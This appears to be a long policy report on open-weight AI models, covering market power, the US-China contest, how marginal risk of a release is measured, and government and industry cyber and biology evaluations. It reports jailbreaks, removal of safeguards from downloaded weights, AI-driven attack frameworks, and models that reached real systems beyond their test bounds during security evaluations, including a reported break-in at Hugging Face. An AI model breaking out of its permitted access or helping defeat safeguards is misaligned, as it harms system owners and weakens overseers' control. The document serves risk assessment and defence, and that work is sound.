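David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the best-known objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that people can reuse and adapt open models. But large technology companies dominate the enormous computing power, data and labour needed to build a leading model, and the access to customers needed to sell it. They conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that talk of openness can help these companies by making them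 look more generous than they are.

Critics are largely right that open releases do not spread the ability to build models. The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Publishing a model's weights does not change that, and more use of open models means more business for the companies that sell chips and rent out data centres.

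The objection is weaker when it comes to who can supply models. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year, and many of them compete to sell the same weights. Those hosts may all depend on a few chip makers, but a customer who can choose among sixteen suppliers is still better off than one who has only one.

Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that control is moving to the "harness", the software around the model that controls what an agent can see, remember and do. Krikorian compares users to farmers who bought their tractors but found that the manufacturer had kept control of the software. A company whose records and working habits are tied to one developer's harness will find it hard to leave, even when a free model would do the job.

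Use of open models is itself concentrated. About 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). Thousands of other products inherit the choices that the makers of those models make about data and behaviour.

### Free models from rich firms

A rich company can give away a model that a smaller one needs to sell. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, its best model, as a closed product, and three days later published the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, points out that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". That is good for buyers, but a start-up that hopes to charge for a model of similar quality may never recover its training costs. Hedlin reports that some American open-weight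 developers already struggle to raise money because investors doubt that a company can profit from weights it gives away.

This may not have reduced the number of developers. Demirer and colleagues found that the number was growing rapidly, mainly because of newcomers with open models. Mistral lost ground after Meta and Alibaba released strong free models, and the European share of new models adapted from existing ones fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. But Mistral was also giving weights away, so developers may have simply preferred the newer models. Firms that build products on existing models save the cost of training one.

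Users of an open model also depend on its maker for the next version. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the developer. A company that publishes weights is therefore counting on a longer-term advantage, and it may stop publishing them if that advantage doesn't appear. Its users can keep and adapt the old version, but they cannot train a successor unless they have the money and computing power.

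### China's lead and the American response

Chinese open-weight models lead in popularity as well as quality. Lambert and Brand tracked Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 major models. Chinese models passed American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. In blind comparisons by users, the best Chinese open model had already overtaken the best American one in December 2024. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by tokens were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese.

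Downloads are a crude measure of use. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that fetches a model once and serves a million people adds one. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese total, largely because of its small models. American developers do better among large models. Six months after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age.

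The scientific papers that Dunivin searched fit the same pattern. Among the papers that relied on a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use.

Some American commentators conclude that the United States should release more open models. Brookings argues that people abroad will adopt the best models available wherever they come from, so rules that discourage American open releases would give China the market. Nagle similarly argues that poorer countries will turn to free models because they cannot afford the alternatives.

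Hedlin also makes the safety argument that American researchers could develop safeguards that are harder to remove and spread them through their own releases. The two governments might also find it easier to agree on standards if both had strong open models to regulate. To pay for this, Hedlin wants Washington to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Another proposal is for closed developers to sell open developers the right to train on closed models' outputs, which is called distillation.

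An American open release meant to win influence in a country such as Kenya also helps Chinese laboratories, because they can download the weights too. CSET noted this early in the debate and warned that access to trained models could weaken the effect of American limits on chip exports.

The fear of Chinese influence also needs some qualification, because a country that runs Qwen on its own machines does not send its data to Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot switch the model off. Subtler influence remains through the censorship and other tendencies trained into the model, and through reliance on a Chinese company for the next version. But people who praise open weights for giving countries independence cannot consistently assume that Chinese open weights will give Beijing the control that a closed service would.

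### What smaller countries gain

Few countries can build leading models. Hedlin cites a count in which the United States produced 59 significant models in 2025, China 35, and France and Britain one each. With open weights, countries that can't build leading models can at least choose where to run one and who may see the data. This choice matters legally as well as politically, because 47 countries, by Mozilla's count, restrict the foreign processing of critical workloads.

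Local control also allows uses that a foreign company might not find profitable. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. In New Zealand, a Māori broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

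These countries still need hardware. India is offering its developers access to 38,231 graphics processors at a subsidised rate, about 40% below the market. A government that downloads a model but rents foreign servers to run it has only moved its dependence from the model's developer to the server company, although the server company is probably easier to replace.

### Which benefits need frontier models?

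Many of these benefits do not require the most capable models to be open. The cassava app needs to run on a phone, and a clinic that wants help sorting letters needs privacy more than a highly capable model. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Small models have also improved greatly. On a test of teaching knowledge, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B nearly matched the best score of April 2024 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost, according to *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025). A government that wants a backup for routine work could also keep an older model it has already tested.

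The best closed models face strong price competition only if open models come close to them in capability. A software company will not stop paying for Claude if the free alternative is a small model that cannot do the company's hardest work. Hugging Face's investigators also needed a capable model. A country that wants its technology adopted abroad has to offer something people would choose over the Chinese alternatives.

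Even so, open models may not need to match closed ones to provide competition. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If a developer held back a powerful model's weights for a few months of safety tests, buyers would still get the savings, but later.

Delay is a bigger problem for the argument about power. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) discusses how a concentrated market for increasingly powerful AI could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. If a company can use its best model to build the next one faster, rivals who receive an equally good model four months later may have fallen further behind. They would also need enough chips to use it.

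## How should the extra risk from an open release be measured?

Holding back a model's weights for a few months is worthwhile only if publishing them now would do enough extra harm. Researchers call that extra harm marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Bengio and colleagues, in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, count only the risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a model explains how to pick a lock, and thousands of videos already do, releasing it adds almost no risk.

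### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. The team had 25 members, some of them at organisations that publish or promote open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They ask anyone who claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse to do six things:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
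2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In phishing, for example, criminals send fake emails to trick people into revealing passwords. A language model can write these emails, but criminals already did so without one, and spam filters catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote them. To show that an open model adds risk, a researcher would therefore need evidence that its emails get past more filters or fool more readers. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. Those six may still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

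The team also considered two specific cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools on systems they knew better, and the team knew of no criminals who had succeeded with an open model. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. Anyone could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and there were already victims. Websites could remove the pictures from their own pages, but not from private channels.

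The judgement about software flaws may not hold today. It rested on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. By July 2026, leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, according to a British government estimate that Hedlin cites.

The answer also depends on which attacker the researcher has in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers often leave this vague, and wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any tests. A lone fraudster may be unable to run the largest open models, while a state's intelligence service could run one but may already have something better. Attackers in between, such as a criminal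 gang with some money and a few competent programmers, may gain the most.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that criminals make 50 attempts a month to break into companies' computers and hold the data for ransom. With existing tools, 2% of attempts succeed, and with a new open-weight model, 5% would. Each success costs the victim $1 million, and another developer will publish a similar model in six months anyway.

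- Without the release: 50 × 0.02 × $1 million × 6 months = $6 million
- With the release: 50 × 0.05 × $1 million × 6 months = $15 million

The marginal risk is $9 million, or nine extra break-ins. The calculation covers only six months because after that the criminals would have a similar model even without the release.

| Change to the example | Marginal risk |
|---|---|
| No change | $9 million |
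| Criminals make 100 attempts a month, with or without the release | $18 million |
| The release attracts new criminals, raising attempts from 50 to 70 a month | $15 million |
| Existing tools already succeed 4% of the time | $3 million |
| The new model succeeds 10% of the time | $24 million |
| Each success costs $10 million | $90 million |
| A similar model will be open in one month | $1.5 million |
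| No similar model will be open for two years | $36 million |
| After three months, defenders push the success rate back to 2% | $4.5 million |

Two people who agree about everything the model can do could still have estimates of the extra risk that differ by a factor of 24, if one expects a rival release in a month and the other in two years.

In an uplift study, researchers estimate how much a model helps by comparing the success rates of people who do a task with it and people who do the task without it, perhaps with only an internet search. But the extra risk also depends on how many people want to commit the crime and when a competitor will publish, and neither can be measured in a laboratory.

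Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the number of attempts, the gap in success rates, the cost and the delay could each be off by a factor of two, the marginal risk could be anywhere from about $0.6 million to $144 million. A developer who reports only the $9 million estimate claims far more precision than the evidence allows.

Expected cost can also hide the risk of a catastrophe. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $9 billion disaster has the same expected cost as nine ordinary break-ins that together cost $9 million, but few governments would treat the two alike.

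Even an accurate figure would not be enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. If the model in the example saved hospitals $50 million, releasing it might be justified despite $9 million of extra crime, though the savings would not go to the victims.

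### The baseline problem

Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 10% to the risk from existing open models. Set today's risk at 100. The first release raises it to 110. The next developer measures from 110, so its model may raise the risk to 121. After five releases, each of which passes the test, the risk is

100 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 161

The total has risen by 61% from the original 100, and an eighth release would take it past 200. If every developer had measured from 100, the second release would have failed.

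*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a choice between measuring extra risk against a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. According to Zhang, OpenAI used a post-AI baseline before releasing gpt-oss, when it compared the model's knowledge of biological risks with that of existing open models. CFG points out that developers have no shared standards for deciding on an open release.

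A developer can also get around the limit by releasing a model in stages. If its new model would raise the risk by 20%, it can publish a weaker version first and the full one a few weeks later. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes this objection and adds that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month.

Companies have written such comparisons into their own rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided it announced the change and kept its safeguards stronger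 than the rival's. Meta's framework counted a model as a critical risk only if some catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this definition excludes a model if an equally dangerous one is already available.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. They do mention a relative test in European transport regulation, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so five approvals in a row would not make travel more dangerous. The 10% rule is a problem because its baseline moves and each new release is allowed to exceed it.

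### Marginal tests and absolute thresholds

An absolute threshold is a limit on risk that stays the same whatever other models are available. In the worked example, break-ins cost $1 million a month before the release and $2.5 million after it. If society had set a limit of $2 million a month, the release would exceed it.

If existing tools had already pushed the cost to $2.4 million, the release would add only $0.1 million a month but would still fail. The developer would have to withhold a useful model while the criminals carried on almost as before. This is the best argument for a marginal test, which measures the difference the developer's decision makes.

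Marginal risk is also easier to estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are too rare to provide good statistics, but researchers can still compare two models on the same task. *MARIA* (2025), a method for assessing AI systems that take over existing work, also relies on comparison, because organisations often have no reliable record of how many mistakes their staff made. That comparison suits a system that replaces an old one, but an open-weight model usually joins the models already in circulation, so its risk adds to theirs.

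Some defenders of open models want the burden of proof to fall on those who would restrict them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default, and that governments should restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable after counting the benefits and they have no cheaper way to reduce that risk.

The case for an absolute threshold is that people suffer the total harm, even though each contribution to it can look small. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* invents an example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building superintelligent AI, and the first to build it has only a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three. The third developer could truthfully say that it added less than three percentage points, but that shouldn't reassure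 anyone when the total risk is so high.

Mature safety-critical industries generally decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers more often use capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. Tse and colleagues want developers to set the warning levels lower for open-weight models, because these models lack the protections a hosted service has against what the tests miss.

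A capability threshold is a rough substitute for a limit on risk because it ignores how many attackers there are and how well their targets can defend themselves. Passing a capability test is also weak evidence of safety. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Developers could use both fixed historical standards and marginal assessments, which compare a new model with those already available, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them as choosing between the two. A marginal assessment helps a company decide about one release. A comparison with a fixed date shows whether total risk is growing too large, which a single company may be unable to fix by withholding one model. An uplift study could measure both if it had one comparison group using 2023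 tools and another using the best open models available at the time of the study.

### "Others will publish it anyway"

If a rival had already published an equally capable model, the marginal risk in the worked example would fall to almost nothing. Supporters of open weights often argue this way. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sums up their position with the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". In their view, criminals will get a capable model from somewhere, so withholding one mostly deprives the people who would have used it for defence.

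This argument is strong when a comparable open model is available and attackers can easily use it. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions always hold. Attackers may not know which model would help them most, or may lack the hardware to run it. They may also achieve more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. A famous company's release could reach people who had never heard of its obscure rival.

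The argument is less convincing as a prediction. If three companies each publish because they expect the other two to, all three models come out, even if none of them wanted to go first. A release can also speed up the development of the rival models that were supposed to make it harmless, because competitors can download the weights and train on the model's outputs.

There is also a moral objection. Williams and colleagues describe a miner who works at five asbestos mines, where the dust from any two would have been enough to kill him. Each mine's owner could say that the man would have died anyway, but some courts would still hold all of them liable.

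A delay still gives defenders time, even if it cannot last. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap between the best closed and open models at about six months, and describes those months as a chance to warn people and prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use such a lead through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could secure their software before similar hacking abilities spread.

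The value of a delay depends on the threat. A software company can repair many flaws in six months, but six months may not be enough to develop and manufacture a vaccine. For fake sexual images, the benefit is mainly fewer victims during those six months. Defenders also have to use the time. If companies leave their systems unpatched, the delay only postpones the attacks.

The same post nevertheless opposes spending political effort on a ban now. It predicts that AI will make attacks slightly worse before it makes them vastly worse, and that governments will act after the first small disaster. It notes that the median death toll is zero among the bioterrorist incidents on Wikipedia's list that did not involve governments. It also concedes that, because such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, there might never be a small disaster to serve as a warning.

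A ban after the first disaster would stop the next release, but it could not recall the models that people had already downloaded. The plan therefore also depends on none of those models being capable of causing the larger disaster.

### Which risks does openness change?

An open release most clearly increases the risk of misuse, since attackers can remove the model's safeguards and use it unobserved. Accidents, in which a model harms someone without anyone intending it, are different because the harm grows with the number of people exposed, as Williams and colleagues point out. If one chatbot already gives dangerous medical advice, a second that does the same still adds harm, so the first does not excuse releasing it.

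Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. There is little evidence about how openness affects this risk. Tse and colleagues left it out of their framework for open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) lists the year's most alarming incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models with unpublished weights. Anthropic had a similar incident.

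Those incidents show that keeping the weights private does not prevent a loss of control, but not that publishing the same models would be safe. The companies with the most capable models were likely to have the first such accidents. Once an open model has the same abilities, thousands of people can run it, some without any monitoring, and no company can shut down every copy. Nor does a rival's dangerous model make the model being released any safer. If each had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be almost 2%.

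*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that there is less reason to worry, because the best closed models would be about six months ahead of open ones and could help people defend themselves. This defense works only if the companies behind the closed models have made them safe, which the post says nobody yet knows how to do.

Openness can reduce concentration of power, at least by letting people run a good model themselves. A developer that counts only misuse will leave this benefit out, and the benefit is hard to measure in the same units as harms such as ransom payments.

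### The argument that frontier development is the immediate danger

Some people who fear AI more than most still think open weights are the wrong target. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 24 November 2026) argues that the greatest current danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. The post calls for a halt to frontier development, which would not require banning open models. It argues that current open models are not capable enough to start recursive self-improvement and that the smaller laboratories using them lack the computing power. The author discloses at the top that they work for a company that serves open-weight models.

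The point about computing power is persuasive, since downloading Kimi K3 does not give anyone the data centres to build a better model. In the post, danielms also says that the frontier companies' lead is probably growing, whereas Hedlin says the gap is narrowing. They may both be right, since danielms is describing models that the companies use internally and Hedlin is mostly describing models they have released.

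The argument is about which danger is most urgent, however, and a larger danger elsewhere does not reduce the misuse of open models. Halting frontier development would also help with misuse, but only once open models had caught up and had no better models to copy.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's response to a proposal that companies wait, perhaps 60 days, before using a new model to train its successor. Patel would start the waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public. He argues that if a company fears what the public might do with the model, it should be even more afraid to let the model build the next one. A company could meet the release condition without publishing the weights, by offering the model through its own service, which it can switch off.

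## What do tests and incidents show about misuse of open models?

To estimate marginal risk, a researcher needs to know what an open-weight model can do and how much earlier a closed model could do it. The best evidence on both questions is about hacking, because researchers can build a network of computers, tell a model to break into it and record how far it gets.

### The capability lag in hacking

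The estimate of four to seven months that Hedlin cites comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The institute tested two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It matched each with a closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between their releases.

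The first test had 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest 8 are for specialists with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had both come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

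The second test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Its 32 steps would take an expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The range of four to seven months therefore applies only to the best open model. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

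The open models were also cheaper. This table gives the average cost, at the developers' advertised prices, of the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model with similar results | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

A full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could pay for about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. A weaker model may be good enough if failed attempts cost almost nothing, though in a real network each failure might alert the victim.

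AISI notes several limits to its study. It did not tune the open models to get their best results, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so the seven-month figure is the weaker of the two. When a model stalled partway through the network, the researchers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long job. AISI also could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

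### Later tests

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar estimate by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The best closed models were still far ahead. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into exploits, which make the software do what an attacker wants. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones and Mythos Preview reached 57%.

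The two governments tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American models' average as 76%. The American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, on about half of the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times.

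The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. An American official had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would have contained little about hacking for Kimi K3 to learn from. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has confirmed it. If it is right, safeguards on closed models also limit the hacking ability of open models distilled from them.

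In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months later, in October, and published its weights in November.

Another estimate of the lag is slightly longer, at 6 to 7 months. Barry based it on an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking tests, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

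| Tester | Open model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | – | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | – | 6–7 |
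| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 |

The tests and models differ, so the small differences between these figures mean little. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July while open models have become more capable. For a hospital or a bank, this increase in capability matters more than the gap, because its security has to withstand attackers using whatever models they can now download.

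Closed models have also improved. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network in every completed run, although its designers had not planted a way in. AISI ran the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they will probably reach that level in the first half of 2027.

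### What the models refuse

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it that had an obvious criminal purpose, even when the testers added a published jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards). But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits for 10 of the ExploitBench flaws without mentioning a crime.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 attempted every offensive hacking task and every biology task with possible harmful uses that it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The two findings on GLM-5.2 are compatible if the model mostly reacts to an openly stated criminal purpose, which a careful criminal would leave out.

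Other open models were not much stricter. V4-Pro refused a few of the British tasks, and the testers simply asked again. Kimi K3 did not refuse to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. More refusals would not always have been better, since attackers and people testing their own defences can make the same request.

People who download a model can remove the safeguards that make it refuse requests. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, xAI and Google can fix their models for every user.

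### From a test score to an attack

The Last Ones test starts after the hardest part of many real attacks, because the model already has access to the network. Nobody is watching for intruders, and nothing happens if the model takes actions that would normally set off an alarm. The designers also made sure the test can be completed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone told it to and had already given it access. A criminal must also choose a victim, avoid being caught and turn the stolen access into money.

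Tests by private companies also suggest that open models do better on well-defined tasks than on whole attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model strongest on the most limited of its three groups of tests. An evaluation cited by Lawfare found that Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, was competitive with leading closed models on structured tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

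One experiment came much closer to a real attack. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before the fixes reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave these fixes to GLM-5.3 and asked it to attack the version of Firefox that people were still using. The model produced web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using about $1,000 of computing for each.

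The team spent more than $100,000 preparing and testing the method against Firefox. A similar sum spent on attacking Chrome achieved nothing. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that besides the exploit, an attacker would need to set up a website and bring victims to it. Criminals are familiar with those steps, though, and would have no reason to repeat the research if someone sold them the finished tool.

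Tests can also underestimate the danger. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works on cyber defence, argues that testing a model by itself misses much of the risk, because attackers use it with other tools and with software that keeps it working on a long task.

### The evidence on biology

There is much less public evidence about biological weapons. A model can carry out a computer attack by itself in a simulated network, but it can't grow or release a pathogen without somebody doing the physical work.

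CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test scored whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so a long, confident and wrong answer would have counted as a serious failure of the safeguards even if it would not have helped an attacker. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks.

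Neither result shows how much the model would help an attacker. Researchers would need to measure that with an uplift study based on harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. The hacking studies are no substitute, because AISI warns that its results are not evidence about other abilities. The case for caution in biology rests mainly on how bad a successful attack could be and how quickly models are improving. These concerns can justify more testing before a release, but they are weaker evidence than a measured increase in what people can do.

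### Attacks that involved open models

Investigators can sometimes tell which model an attacker used. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LAMEHUG, malware that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for the computers it had infected. The team had a copy of the malware, which contained its instructions to the model and sent them to a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face's service. Someone who used Qwen on their own machine to prepare an attack would leave much less evidence.

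Criminals have taken an interest in newer models, though the evidence here is only forum discussion. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking.

The most important official statement came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026. The agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It blamed the wide availability of attack frameworks, which are programs that direct a model through the stages of a break-in, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models without permission. The NCSC had earlier forecast that most groups would adapt existing commercial and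 open models, since few could build their own.

The agency did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access. It said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks searched faster and more thoroughly than people do and cost little to run. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, although future versions may be quieter. So far, AI seems to have changed the number and speed of attacks more than their nature.

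The framework that most worried the NCSC was Artex, which a Chinese security engineer published in August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Artex can work with any large language model and that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The engineer denied responsibility for the crimes and later deleted the code, but other people had already copied it, as they do with open model weights.

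A 5 December FBI notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), describes AI-driven campaigns that have targeted critical infrastructure, government and the police since at least October. A day later, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had connected Artex to break-ins at both agencies.

These attacks do not show how much open models contributed, because Artex also works with closed ones. The FBI tells organisations to look for signs such as sudden bursts of traffic and the word "artex" in file names. These would help a victim identify the framework, but not the model it used.

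### Attacks and accidents with closed models

Anthropic has published far more detailed accounts of criminals using its own models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, suspected Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Their AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it.

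Other cases involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Others stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack more organisations. Anthropic saw this activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but found no malicious hacking with the more capable Fable and Mythos. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they do not represent typical misuse.

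Keeping weights private did not prevent these attacks, but it let Anthropic cut off the attackers once it noticed them and then share what it learned with the authorities.

Closed models have also attacked real systems, though by accident rather than through misuse. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by simple means, such as reusing passwords or exposed keys. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was more sophisticated because the model found previously unknown flaws, according to Booz Allen. These companies had some of the best security staff in the industry. A small firm that gave a similarly capable open model the same freedom might not notice what it was doing.

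### Why counts of incidents mislead

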